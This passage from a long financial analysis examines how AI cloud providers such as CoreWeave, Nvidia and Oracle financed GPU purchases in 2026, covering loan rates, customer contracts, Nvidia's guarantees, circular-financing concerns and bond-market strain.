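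DDTL 5.5 has a higher effective rate than the unsecured notes, even though its lenders have a claim on the chips as well as on CoreWeave. An effective rate mostly reflects the terms CoreWeave could get on the day it borrowed, so the notes' rate didn't rise when their price fell in October.

The eight-point gap between DDTL 1.0 and DDTL 4.0 can't be due entirely to Meta, because in 2023, when DDTL 1.0 was made, CoreWeave was tiny and hardly anyone had lent against GPUs. The comparison between March and May 2026 is better evidence of how the customer affects pricing. So are the two interest rates within DDTL 2.0, where the same lenders charged about twice the margin for customers without an investment-grade rating.

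To see what the rates mean for a borrower, take the earlier example of an SPV that borrows $70 million to buy $100 million of chips. This time it makes level monthly payments of interest and principal together for 54 months, about the length of CoreWeave's repayment schedules on DDTL 5.0 and 5.5. (CoreWeave leaves the exact schedules out of its filings.)

| Effective rate | Yearly payment | Total interest |
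|---|---|---|
| 7% | $18.2m | $11.8m |
| 9% | $19.0m | $15.4m |
| 11% | $19.8m | $19.1m |
| 15% | $21.5m | $26.7m |

Lowering the rate from 15% to 7% cuts the interest by more than half but the yearly payment by only about 15%. The loan is so short that the SPV must repay an average of $15.6 million of principal a year at either rate. The rate matters more on a 30-year mortgage, where it can determine whether the borrower can afford the house.

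The customer's credit may matter more for how much CoreWeave can borrow. Suppose a contract leaves $25 million a year after running costs. That supports a loan of about $84 million at 7% interest with a coverage ratio of 1.15, but only about $65 million at 11% with a ratio of 1.35. CoreWeave would have to raise the $19 million difference elsewhere, probably at a higher cost. In practice, both loans would be smaller because lenders normally want more room than the minimum ratio provides.

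### The limits of a take-or-pay contract

A take-or-pay contract protects lenders if the customer needs less computing power than it ordered or the market rent falls, but only once CoreWeave has delivered the capacity.

CoreWeave was late with one large delivery in 2025. The customer agreed to a new schedule and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value, Fortune (2025) reported, but CoreWeave received the money later than planned. On a $70 million loan at 11%, a six-month delay would cost almost $4 million in interest before any rent came in. DDTL 4.0 sets a date for repayments to begin on a late data center site, so CoreWeave can't count on its lenders to wait as the customer did.

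A customer that no longer wanted the capacity might use a delay to leave, if the contract allowed it. DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0, like DDTL 1.0, can go into default early over trouble with a major contract, but the lenders would then be left with chips that no longer had a customer.

CoreWeave and a customer can also agree to change a contract, and a lower price would normally weaken the lenders' position even though no one had defaulted. The lenders behind DDTL 2.1, a related facility, guarded against this with a clause in September 2025. If a customer covered by the clause negotiates a smaller or shorter contract, CoreWeave must keep repaying on the old schedule unless those lenders agree to change it. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the difference must then come from somewhere other than the contract. In practice it would come from CoreWeave, which guarantees all its DDTLs except DDTL 4.0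 and part of DDTL 3.0.

The hardest case for lenders is a customer that wants the capacity but can't pay for it. AI labs that spend more than they earn pay part of their computing bills with money from investors. If investors stop funding a lab, it may not be able to keep its promise to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Lenders to DDTL 3.0 took that risk with OpenAI and charged 1.75 percentage points more than lenders later charged on a loan backed by Meta's contract, which is an extra $17.5 million a year for each $1 billion borrowed.

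DDTL 5.5 spreads the risk a little. Bloomberg linked it to capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, according to The Energy Mag. The trading firms don't need money from AI investors to pay their bills. Jane Street also invested $1 billion in CoreWeave after expanding its business with the company. It would lose money if CoreWeave failed, which gives it a reason to be flexible about a late delivery.

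### Why Microsoft and Meta rent

Lenders prefer neoclouds with customers such as Microsoft and Meta. In June 2026, IO Fund's *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* put Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds at about $60 billion, spread across CoreWeave, Nebius and privately held companies such as Nscale. Meta had committed $35.2 billion to CoreWeave alone, including $21 billion in a recent expansion. IO Fund's total for the two hyperscalers was more than $120 billion, which implies that Meta had committed roughly $25 billion to other neoclouds.

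Both companies build their own data centers and can borrow far more cheaply than CoreWeave, so the most convincing reason for them to rent is speed. A new data center needs a large supply of electricity, which can take years to arrange, and neoclouds had secured some early. CoreWeave and Nebius had each contracted for 3.5 gigawatts, but most of that wasn't running yet. CoreWeave was aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, and Nebius for 0.8 to 1 gigawatt of connected power. A hyperscaler that rents to avoid construction delays may therefore still have to wait for CoreWeave to bring new capacity online.

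IO Fund, which sells stock research, also says hyperscalers rent chips to report less capital spending, which investors were watching closely in 2026. Much of the rental cost appears instead as an operating expense over the years of the contract, and CoreWeave does the borrowing. Renting also means the hyperscaler doesn't own the chips when they are old, which is useful if it expects their value to fall quickly.

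The financing seems fairly cheap for Meta. The bonds for its Hyperion campus paid 6.6%, about a point more than Meta's ordinary bonds, according to The Information. If Meta's own borrowing costs about 5.6%, the 7% on DDTL 4.0 is 1.4 points higher, or some $120 million a year on $8.5 billion. This comparison is rough because the debts have different maturities and dates. Meta presumably pays the difference through the rent, along with CoreWeave's profit. That may be a small price, relative to contracts worth at least $19 billion, for getting the chips sooner and leaving the debt with someone else.

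The commitments gave neoclouds a great deal to borrow against. CoreWeave's backlog, the money customers have contracted to pay but haven't yet paid, reached $99.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025. CoreWeave must buy more chips before it can collect most of it.

### New lenders

In 2023 CoreWeave had to persuade a handful of private credit firms to finance its chips. By the summer of 2026, mutual funds, insurers and investors in leveraged loans (loans to companies with junk ratings) were lending to neoclouds or to the companies that build data centers.

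Many of them bought privately placed bonds under Rule 144A, a US securities rule. The borrower sells the bonds to an investment bank, which immediately resells them to institutions managing at least $100 million. The institutions can trade the bonds among themselves, and the borrower doesn't have to make the full disclosures of a public sale. Data center developers and neoclouds raised $71.9 billion this way in 26 deals between May 2025 and July 2026, according to Dealogic data in The Information. Much of the money went into buildings, so the total is a poor measure of lending against chips.

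The logic is similar to that of DDTL 4.0. A new SPV has no record, but investors will lend to it if a hyperscaler or leading AI lab has agreed to be the tenant. Some of these bonds financed 90% to 95% of a project's cost, compared with 60% to 80% for a typical loan from a project finance bank. That leaves little equity to absorb a loss. Suppose a building that cost $100 million sells for $85 million after a default, before any principal has been repaid. Lenders who financed 70% of the cost get all their principal back, while those who financed 95% lose $10 million.

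Ordinary savers own some of this debt through funds, although the rule bars them from buying it directly. At the end of March 2026 the Pimco Income Fund held $4.2 billion of the Hyperion bonds, about 1.9% of its portfolio. Roughly a third of the fund's assets are in share classes aimed at retail investors. The risk had spread far beyond the original specialist lenders, though a fund could survive losing a 1.9% holding.

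Smaller neoclouds benefited too. Lambda, which is backed by Nvidia, borrowed $926 million for 4.4 years to buy GPUs, at 3 points over SOFR and 99.5 cents on the dollar, according to debtserious's *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*. Those terms are better than CoreWeave got on either of its guaranteed loans in 2026, which would make sense if Lambda's customer had a strong credit rating. The same digest lists a $441 million debt financing for Global AI, a two-year-old company. Global AI had $6.2 billion of contracted revenue, but only $1 billion of that came from infrastructure it had already built and delivered. Its lenders were therefore relying on signed contracts and on the company's ability to carry them out.

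CoreWeave itself also borrowed heavily without pledging a customer's contract. In the second quarter it raised more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible bonds, including its first Eurobond. It also borrowed from equipment makers and owed them $4.7 billion at the end of March. Between January and September its total debt grew by $25.9 billion after repayments, and Cape Fear Advisors traces only about $8.0 billion of that to the SPVs that hold customer contracts. The other $17.9 billion was debt of the parent company or financing from vendors.

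So for more than two-thirds of the increase, lenders were relying largely on CoreWeave as a whole. They were also, in effect, counting on it to have cash left over after each SPV had paid its own lenders. Meta's credit helps these lenders only indirectly, because DDTL 4.0's lenders have first claim on the cash from Meta's contract.

In June, Morgan Stanley forecast that more than $570 billion of AI-related debt would be issued worldwide in 2026, according to Oklahoma Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. Its strategists mentioned a lower figure, $500 billion, on their podcast that month. Companies had issued almost $236 billion by the end of May, four times as much as in the same months of 2025. That is about $47 billion a month, and reaching $570 billion would take about $48 billion a month for the rest of the year. Investors would therefore have to keep buying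 at roughly the same pace, which was already unprecedented for AI debt. At that pace, the total would have been about $430 billion by early October, when AFP put tech companies' borrowing at around $500 billion. If the two counts cover roughly the same debt, companies had borrowed even faster than Morgan Stanley expected.

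## June to August 2026: Nvidia backs its own buyers

Neoclouds without a customer like Meta pay more for their loans and have to put in more of their own money. By the summer of 2026 Nvidia was helping with both problems. It bought shares in some of its customers and promised to pay landlords or buy computing capacity if those customers got into trouble.

Nvidia (2026) disclosed up to $164.5 billion of such guarantees and commitments in its report for the quarter to 26 July. It had also invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers, according to a count by The Information cited in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026).

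| Support | Amount | What makes Nvidia pay |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI cloud providers | Over $7bn | Nothing further: Nvidia pays when it invests |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' data center leases | $3.5bn | The neocloud defaults on its lease |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's campus in Ohio | $105bn | The tenant defaults after the lease has begun |
| Promises to buy computing capacity | $36bn | The neocloud doesn't sell the capacity to anyone else |
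| Leases Nvidia signed for other companies to take over | $20bn | No other company takes over the lease |

The Ohio guarantees make up almost two-thirds of the $164.5 billion. Nvidia signed them in August, after the quarter ended, and they support OpenAI and its landlord, not a neocloud. Without them the total is $59.5 billion, so the headline figure of more than $170 billion "for neoclouds" greatly overstates the backing available to companies like CoreWeave.

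Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion to $118 billion in the next quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). If its capacity promises and leases stayed the same, the total including them is now $174 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October.

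### Buying shares in customers

Nvidia holds shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three publicly traded neoclouds. Its investments help them cover the part of a chip purchase that lenders won't finance. If lenders finance 70% of the equipment's cost, each dollar of equity supports $3.33 of purchases, of which the neocloud borrows $2.33. At the 90% that CoreWeave's lenders allowed on the Meta loan, each dollar would support $10 of purchases.

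Nvidia's $2 billion investment in CoreWeave could therefore support up to $6.7 billion of purchases at the 70% rate. The true figure is lower because a neocloud also spends its shareholders' money on buildings, wages and interest, and part of its equipment spending goes to other suppliers.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75% in the July quarter. If the whole $3.33 went to Nvidia, it would make $2.50 of gross profit on a $1 investment. Profit on chips the customer would have bought anyway doesn't count as a return on that investment. If the shares became worthless, Nvidia would therefore recover its dollar only if the investment made possible at least 40% of the purchases.

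Nvidia loses money on the shares it owns as soon as their price falls, even if no one has defaulted and triggered a guarantee. Its holdings go far beyond neoclouds and include OpenAI, Anthropic and SB Energy, the company developing the Ohio campus. In July it had $47.7 billion of stakes in listed companies, $47.9 billion in private ones and $3.3 billion in firms that finance infrastructure, and it had committed to invest another $25 billion.

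Rising share prices helped Nvidia gain $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the first half of its fiscal year, about a sixth of its pre-tax income. Much of this gain was on paper, and Nvidia couldn't have turned it into cash immediately because temporary restrictions on selling covered $36.9 billion of the listed shares it held.

### Guaranteeing the rent

A neocloud needs a building with enough electricity to run its chips. Landlords may hesitate to build one for a young company that might fail before the lease ends. Nvidia has therefore guaranteed the data center leases of some neoclouds, which means it must pay the landlord if the neocloud defaults.

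As of July, Nvidia could owe at most $3.5 billion under these guarantees, an amount that falls as the neoclouds pay their rent over five to seven years. The neoclouds have also put $712 million in escrow, which would absorb some of the loss. Nvidia is in effect selling protection against the failure of its own customers, and it classifies the guarantees as credit derivatives, the same family of contracts as credit default swaps.

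The Ohio guarantees back leases under which an affiliate of OpenAI will rent about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity from SB Energy in nine phases. The first phase should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase starts. It covers defined parts of the rent and power payments and shrinks over a 20-year term.

A complete default by OpenAI would cost Nvidia about $5.3 billion a year if the $105 billion were spread evenly over those 20 years and Nvidia had to cover missed payments only as they fell due. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter alone. The bill could be much larger if the contract lets the landlord demand many years of payments at once. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports that Nvidia filed the agreement as a "residual value guaranty",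 which can require one large payment at the end.

In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the Ohio support applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If the project stalls earlier, Nvidia owes nothing, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This leaves the risk of a half-built campus with whoever finances the early work. Technopolis News also mentions reports that Kress had cut the guarantee from $250 billion. Kress became interim chief executive that month, after the company announced the resignation of its co-founder, Jensen Huang, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026).

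In return, the Ohio site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia may also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there, but it doesn't have to. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, which shows that they are meant to let OpenAI rely on Nvidia's credit until its own is strong enough.

### Promising to buy unsold capacity

A neocloud without enough signed customers can't offer lenders a contract like Meta's. Nvidia can partly make up for this by promising to pay for a minimum share of a data center's capacity. Fortune (2026) reports that if outside customers bring in more than that minimum, Nvidia takes a cut of the extra revenue.

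Suppose a data center could earn $100 million a year, and Nvidia guarantees the first $60 million in return for a quarter of anything above it. (The real percentages aren't public.) If customers pay the full $100 million, Nvidia collects $10 million. If they pay only $30 million, Nvidia has to buy another $30 million of capacity. Lenders can count on $60 million either way and size their loan accordingly.

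Weak demand alone can make this promise cost Nvidia money, even if nobody defaults. The neocloud may also stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a higher price, so Nvidia mostly ends up with capacity that no other customer will pay more for. Nvidia can use some of that capacity for its own research, which makes its loss smaller than the amount it pays. In July, such commitments totaled $36 billion, with about $6 billion to $8 billion due in each of the next four fiscal years and the rest later.

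In June, Nvidia agreed to backstop the purchase of server racks by Firmus, an Australian neocloud. The racks are worth an estimated $15 billion and hold at least 170,000 GPUs.

Nvidia signed the $20 billion of leases itself, for terms of about 15 years, and expects to transfer them to other companies before or after they start in fiscal 2028 and 2029. If no one takes over a lease, Nvidia remains the tenant. Hudson Labs, which summarizes company filings, lists long leases and unsold cloud capacity among the obligations that Nvidia could be left with if its partners fail.

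### Guaranteeing the value of used chips

Lenders also worried about what the chips would be worth later. In some deals, Nvidia guarantees a residual value of up to 25%, according to 张's *AI版金融创新*, a Chinese article from August on AI chip financing. If that means 25% of the purchase price, a 25% guarantee would require Nvidia to pay when the used chips sell for less than a quarter of their original price.

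In a five-year version of the earlier example, lenders advance $70 million against $100 million of chips. With a $25 million guarantee from Nvidia, they can leave $25 million of principal until the end and collect only $45 million from the rent before then. The average principal payment falls from $14 million a year to $9 million. If the chips lose 35% of their value each year, they will be worth $11.6 million at the end, and Nvidia will owe $13.4 million. If they lose 45% a year, they will be worth about $5 million, and Nvidia will owe about $20 million.

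Nvidia is well placed to bear this risk because it knows more than any lender about how long its chips last and what is coming next. But it also causes much of the risk, since each new generation of chips makes the older ones less attractive to rent. It plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and success with these chips would raise the cost of its promises about old ones. The July list of guarantees has no separate entry for used chips, so these promises were probably still few or small.

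### The June bond sale

Nvidia also borrowed while it was extending this support. In June it set out to sell $20 billion of bonds, its first since 2021, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026). It sold $25 billion, and investors reportedly placed about $85 billion of orders. The bonds mature between 2028 and 2056 and pay from 4.25% to 5.625%, or about $1.2 billion of interest a year in total. At the rates on its unsecured notes, CoreWeave would pay about twice as much interest on the same amount.

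Nvidia sold the bonds for "general corporate purposes" and didn't tie them to its customers. It hardly needed the money for factories, since other companies make its chips, and Axios put its expected capital spending for the year at just under $8 billion. In the July quarter it returned about $26 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, slightly more than the bonds raised. The sale gave Nvidia more cash both to support its customers and to buy its own shares, and either could equally well be described as the reason it borrowed.

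The gap between Nvidia's borrowing costs and CoreWeave's also explains why Nvidia's support is worth so much to a neocloud. A promise from Nvidia lets lenders treat part of a risky project as a claim on one of the world's most profitable companies, and it costs Nvidia almost nothing on the day it signs.

### The $500 billion platform

In August Nvidia signed memoranda of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The plan was to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for SPVs that own chips. That is close to the $570 billion Morgan Stanley forecast for all AI-related debt in 2026.

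A memorandum of understanding records what the signatories intend and usually doesn't oblige anyone to lend. The $500 billion is therefore a target, unlike the $8.5 billion that lenders committed to CoreWeave in March. Four of the six firms or their affiliates joined the SpaceX lease in October, so the memorandum may have led to some funding, though they could have financed that lease without it.

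Parekh writes that Nvidia hoped to make GPUs as routine for investors to value as aircraft or shipping containers. That would address the shortage of appraisals and resale prices that McNulty described. Six large firms lending on similar terms could produce useful price records, but only after enough loans had ended and enough used chips had been resold.

Nvidia's exposure would depend on how much more it guaranteed. If all $500 billion went on chips and Nvidia guaranteed 25% of the price, it could owe another $125 billion, more than all its guarantees in October. That is an upper bound, because only some deals reportedly carry such a guarantee.

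### Circular financing

Critics object that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. It invests in a neocloud, which uses the money to borrow more and buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports the revenue, investors see strong demand, and the shares of both companies rise, which makes the next round of investment easier. In June, IO Fund counted Nvidia's investments and backstops among its red flags for CoreWeave and Nebius. It argued that both companies were growing very fast without the cash or cash flow of the big technology companies, which pushed them toward circular arrangements.

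By March 2025, Nvidia also had a $1.3 billion deal, known as Project Osprey, to rent its chips back from its customer CoreWeave. In July 2026, it had commitments to buy $29 billion of cloud services for its own research, which the $164.5 billion doesn't include.

The usual comparison is with Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone and internet equipment and helped new telecom companies buy it in the late 1990s. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless network company. When Lucent stopped lending in 2001, Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks, and Lucent lost both a borrower and a customer. The Lucent and Nortel figures below are the total commitments commonly given in accounts of the telecom crash. The Nvidia row uses its October guarantees and its expected revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027.

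| Company | Support for customers | Yearly revenue | Support as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | About $8.1bn | About $34bn | 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | About $3.1bn | About $30bn | 10% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | $118bn | About $424bn | 28% |

By this measure Nvidia's support is slightly larger than Lucent's, and including the capacity promises and leases would raise it to about 41% of revenue. It looks much safer relative to profit, because Nvidia earns $118 billion in less than six months, whereas Lucent's commitments equaled several years of its profit. Lucent and Nortel also stood to lose cash they had advanced, since their commitments were largely loans, while most of Nvidia's $118 billion covers leases that haven't started.

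Kress made much the same distinction in August: "Independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits. We're not making loans." Kress said Nvidia gets paid twice when it makes capacity promises, for the hardware and then through its share of the rent. Kress's answer to the danger of a default was that Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable", meaning another customer can use the chips, and that the commitments wouldn't all come due together.

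Nvidia isn't the lender in these deals, but it has promised to cover part of the loss. A bank that can count on $60 million a year from Nvidia doesn't have to believe that customers will pay that much. Its willingness to lend is therefore good evidence of Nvidia's credit but only weak evidence of demand for computing.

Nvidia also gives some investment-grade customers longer to pay, between 90 days and a year, which works like a short loan. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculates that Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days, with customers owing $63 billion in July. At 45 days they would have owed about $47 billion, so the slower payment amounts to roughly $16 billion of extra credit.

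### Does the support create demand?

Nvidia's support might lead to purchases that nobody would otherwise want, or it might help companies with willing customers get financing despite lenders' caution. Chip sales rise in both cases, so sales figures are not enough to tell which is happening.

Some of the evidence favors Nvidia. Meta's credit allowed CoreWeave to borrow $8.5 billion against its contract with Meta, and a shortage of chips to rent pushed up prices in the spring. Nvidia's capacity promises come to about $7 billion a year, a small sum compared with the roughly $40 billion of data center equipment it sold to customers other than hyperscalers in the July quarter alone. In the August results statement from Nvidia (2026), Huang argued that a single lab had been driving the buildout a year earlier and that several were now growing at once.

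OpenAI is a harder case. It surely wants the 4.25-gigawatt Ohio campus, but it may not be able to pay for it over 20 years. Reasonable doubt about its ability to pay was an obstacle to financing, which Nvidia's guarantee removes. If OpenAI's revenue grows enough, the guarantee will have cost nothing and brought forward a sound project. Otherwise, it will have paid for a campus that the market would not have built at that size.

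The exclusivity clause could also shift some sales to Nvidia from its rivals, because OpenAI might otherwise have filled part of the campus with a competitor's chips. Parekh sees a similar motive in Nvidia's support for neoclouds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all design their own chips, which gives Nvidia good reason to help other customers grow.

Firmus is the clearest candidate for demand created by Nvidia's backing. It needs Nvidia to backstop $15 billion of racks, presumably because it hasn't signed enough customers to satisfy lenders. It may still sign them, as CoreWeave did.

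Nvidia's share of rental revenue would be a better sign of outside demand than a fall in the $36 billion of capacity promises. That share grows only if outside customers pay more than the guaranteed minimum, while the promises shrink both when outside customers use the capacity and when Nvidia uses it for its own research. If Nvidia's purchases of capacity grew faster than its research needs, that would suggest weak outside demand.

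Nvidia's support seems mostly to have sped up purchases that somebody wanted, and to have shifted some of them to Nvidia. The case that it created demand is strongest where Nvidia's promise replaces a customer contract, as it may at Firmus.

### When many customers fail together

Moving chips to other customers, as Kress described, would keep Nvidia's loss small if one neocloud failed while the rest were short of capacity. Another company would take over the chips, perhaps at a slightly lower rent. But if neoclouds failed because there was too much capacity, the chips would be hard to move, since every possible buyer would have idle chips too.

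Suppose Nvidia backs ten neoclouds, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If they all depend on the same thing, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all ten fail. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second Nvidia has to plan for paying on all ten at once. The actual risk lies between these two cases.

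The risk of several defaults at once is probably much higher than it would be if the defaults were unrelated. 张 cites an estimate by the website Groundbreaker that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2.1 trillion of signed future business at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. 张 compares this with the mortgage securities of 2008, which looked diversified but all depended on US house prices, and sees OpenAI's ability to keep raising money as the common factor now. OpenAI is also the tenant behind 89% of Nvidia's guarantees.

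张 goes further, arguing that slower growth would be enough to break the structure. That seems too strong for a loan like CoreWeave's in March, which Meta's payments under its existing contract can repay even if Meta never rents another chip. The argument is more plausible when a borrower has to refinance, or when a lab pays its computing bills from its latest funding round.

In a broad slump, Nvidia would also lose money on all its kinds of support at once, just as its own sales dropped. Its shares in neoclouds would fall, it would have to take on unsold capacity, and it would struggle to find others to take over its leases. As of July, it had also promised its suppliers $279 billion, including $87 billion in the next fiscal year. If revenue fell to half the October level, Nvidia would need only about $58 billion of supplies that year at its current margin. It might be able to cancel or postpone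 some of the rest.

Even so, Nvidia could probably keep its promises. If its revenue halved while its margin and operating expenses stayed the same, it would still make an operating profit of about $34 billion a quarter, before any write-offs. A lender with a signed guarantee from Nvidia would be fairly well protected.

Most lenders to neoclouds don't have a guarantee from Nvidia. Outside the Ohio project, Nvidia's guarantees came to about $13 billion in October, less than half of CoreWeave's debt at the end of 2025. Nvidia would be free to refuse to help customers whose debts it hasn't guaranteed, though their lenders may hope it would step in. In a slump, it would have less money and more customers asking for help. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia was already looking more closely at which companies to help.

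## Early October 2026: Oracle and other large borrowers strain the bond market

According to news reports from 6 to 9 October 2026, Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom were together seeking more than $150 billion to pay for AI chips. More than half of that was still under discussion. *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了* (董) is the source of the total, which consists of $60 billion for Anthropic's chips, over $50 billion for OpenAI's and $40 billion for SpaceX's. The total excludes Oracle's plan because nobody had published a figure for it.

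| Financing | Reported amount | Stage around 8 October | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom for Anthropic, senior debt | $42bn | Banks were selling it to investors | Custom |
| Broadcom for Anthropic, junior debt | $18bn | Blackstone led it and put in $9bn | Custom |
| Broadcom for OpenAI | $30bn to over $50bn | Early talks | Custom |
| SpaceX | $40bn | Talks with banks and investors | Nvidia |
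| Oracle | Not public | Talks with Apollo and Goldman Sachs | Nvidia |

The range for OpenAI comes from Bloomberg, which reported $30 billion, and The Wall Street Journal, which reported over $50 billion. Using Bloomberg's figure lowers the total to $130 billion.

Only the Anthropic financing was far along. 许 describes it as closed in *CDS集体狂飙、“SpaceX们”仍在疯狂借钱！AI债务狂潮还能坚持多久？*, although banks were still inviting investors to join the $42 billion senior part. Both can be true, because banks often commit the money first and sell the debt later, carrying the risk in between. If investors had paid only 97 cents on the dollar, as they reportedly did for CoreWeave's August loan, the banks would have been about $1.3 billion short unless they could offer investors better terms at the borrower's expense.

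SpaceX was at a much earlier stage. Some of the investors it approached reportedly said they had received only a two-page memo with pictures of space. SpaceX still signed a lease of about the same size later that month.

### Borrowing for Nvidia's competitors

Broadcom develops AI chips for particular customers. The chips for Anthropic are presumably Google's tensor processing units, which Broadcom helps design, and the chip for OpenAI is its own, called Jalapeño. Between $90 billion and $110 billion of the reported total would therefore buy chips that compete with Nvidia's. Only SpaceX's $40 billion and Oracle's unknown amount were meant for Nvidia chips, so the total is poor evidence of borrowing to buy them.

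The Broadcom deals still affect companies that borrow to buy GPUs. The deals draw on the same lenders, including Apollo and Blackstone, so they could make the next loan to a neocloud more expensive. If the custom chips work well, they will also add to the supply of computing power and could push down GPU rents. Broadcom could raise about $600 billion over the next few years, according to 金融界's *近5000亿美元新债压顶，科技巨头AI基建融资引发违约担忧* (2026).

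The Anthropic debt has two layers, and the junior lenders take losses before the senior lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying and the lenders recovered $48 billion of the $60 billion, the junior lenders would bear the entire $12 billion loss, including $6 billion for Blackstone. They would lose two-thirds of their money. The senior lenders would lose money only if the total loss exceeded $18 billion, or 30% of the debt.

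### Oracle's contracts and cash

Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May. The table combines figures from Oracle (2026), Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*, and EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

| | Year to May 2026 | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $32.0bn | $23.1bn |
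| Capital spending | $55.7bn | $28.5bn |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7bn | −$5.4bn |
| Contracted future revenue at the end | $638bn | $664bn |

Oracle had not published results for the following quarter by early December.

Oracle's big apparent improvement in the August quarter relied on customers' prepayments, which supplied $11.4 billion of its operating cash flow. Without them, the shortfall would have been $16.8 billion. Since prepayments reduce what Oracle can collect later, it needs either new ones or much higher income from its finished data centers.

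Oracle's customers are also paying for or supplying more of the chips themselves. The Next Web reported that by the end of the fiscal year, customers had prepaid for or agreed to supply $75 billion of hardware. This helps Oracle a great deal but helps the lending chain less, because an AI lab may have to raise the same money from its own investors or lenders.

Much of the $664 billion depends on one such lab. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and Oracle’s $300B Stargate Deal* (2025). Scott (2026) writes in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* that the contract runs for five years. If OpenAI has used little of the capacity so far, the contract makes up about 45% of Oracle's contracted revenue. It averages $60 billion a year, while Oracle expects total revenue of at least $90 billion in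 fiscal 2027.

Oracle has made much longer promises to its landlords. At the end of August it had signed $288 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, more than twice its debt of about $125 billion. The figure was $100 billion a year earlier, and it jumped to $248 billion in one quarter, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Some of Oracle's data center leases run for 15 to 19 years. If all the leases that hadn't started ran that long, with even payments, and the customers left after five years, Oracle would still owe between $192 billion and $212 billion in rent. It could probably find new customers for many of the buildings, since they would have power connections, but it might have to charge less and buy new chips.

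### Leasing a gigawatt of chips

董 reports that the Nvidia chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $50 billion to $60 billion. If Oracle borrowed $55 billion to buy them, its debt would rise by 44%. S&P already rates the company one notch above junk.

In early October Oracle was talking to Apollo and Goldman Sachs about setting up a separate company, funded by outside investors, that would buy chips and lease them to Oracle. The arrangement would be much like the one that buys chips for SpaceX. Oracle hoped to complete the deal by the end of the year. Market participants thought it could reduce Oracle's borrowing in the near term and ease the pressure on its credit rating, according to 金融界.

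Oracle would owe rent instead of loan repayments. At the rate estimated earlier for SpaceX's February lease, 23 cents a year per dollar of chips, the rent on $55 billion would be about $12.7 billion a year, or 40% of Oracle's operating cash flow in fiscal 2026. Under a lease like SpaceX's, Oracle would have to pay even if its own customer stopped paying. US accounting rules require a company to record a liability for any lease of more than a year once the lease starts, so the term "off-balance-sheet" describes the vehicle's loans better than Oracle's promise to pay rent.

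Oracle would no longer bear the risk that the used chips are worth less than expected, unless it guaranteed their value as Meta did for its Hyperion campus. Oracle's existing bondholders would gain little. They would avoid sharing their claim with the holders of $55 billion of new bonds, but they would have no claim on the chips, and the rent would use up cash that could otherwise repay them.

OpenAI's contract works out to about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt, so the rent would leave Oracle only around $0.7 billion for the building, power and staff. Oracle presumably wouldn't sign a lease on those terms. It may have bought cheaper, older chips for the first sites, OpenAI may be paying for some of the hardware, or the investors may expect the used chips to sell for a good price. The rent would fall by about $1.1 billion a year for each 10% of their purchase price that the chips retained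 after five years.

### When the building is late

In late September a force majeure event (one outside a party's control that excuses it from a contract deadline) hit Project Jupiter, the large data center that Oracle plans to use in New Mexico. In early October Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt campus in Wisconsin also ran into trouble, reportedly over its power supply. By then the yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2056 had risen above 8%, more than the average for companies rated single-B, which is well into junk.

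If Oracle borrowed $55 billion at 7.5% for a gigawatt of chips and the building opened six months late, it would owe about $2.1 billion of interest for those months, and about $6.7 billion of revenue (at OpenAI's average price) would arrive later than planned. The revenue wouldn't be lost if OpenAI accepted a later end date, as CoreWeave's customer did in 2025. But if chip prices fell 35% a year, the chips would lose more than $10 billion of their value during the delay, far more than the interest.

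Oracle can avoid much of this if it learns of the delay early enough to postpone the chips or install them elsewhere. But even if force majeure excuses the landlord, OpenAI could hold Oracle to the original date unless their contract has a similar clause. According to one report in October, Oracle was supplying a data center with natural gas by truck, apparently to stay on schedule.

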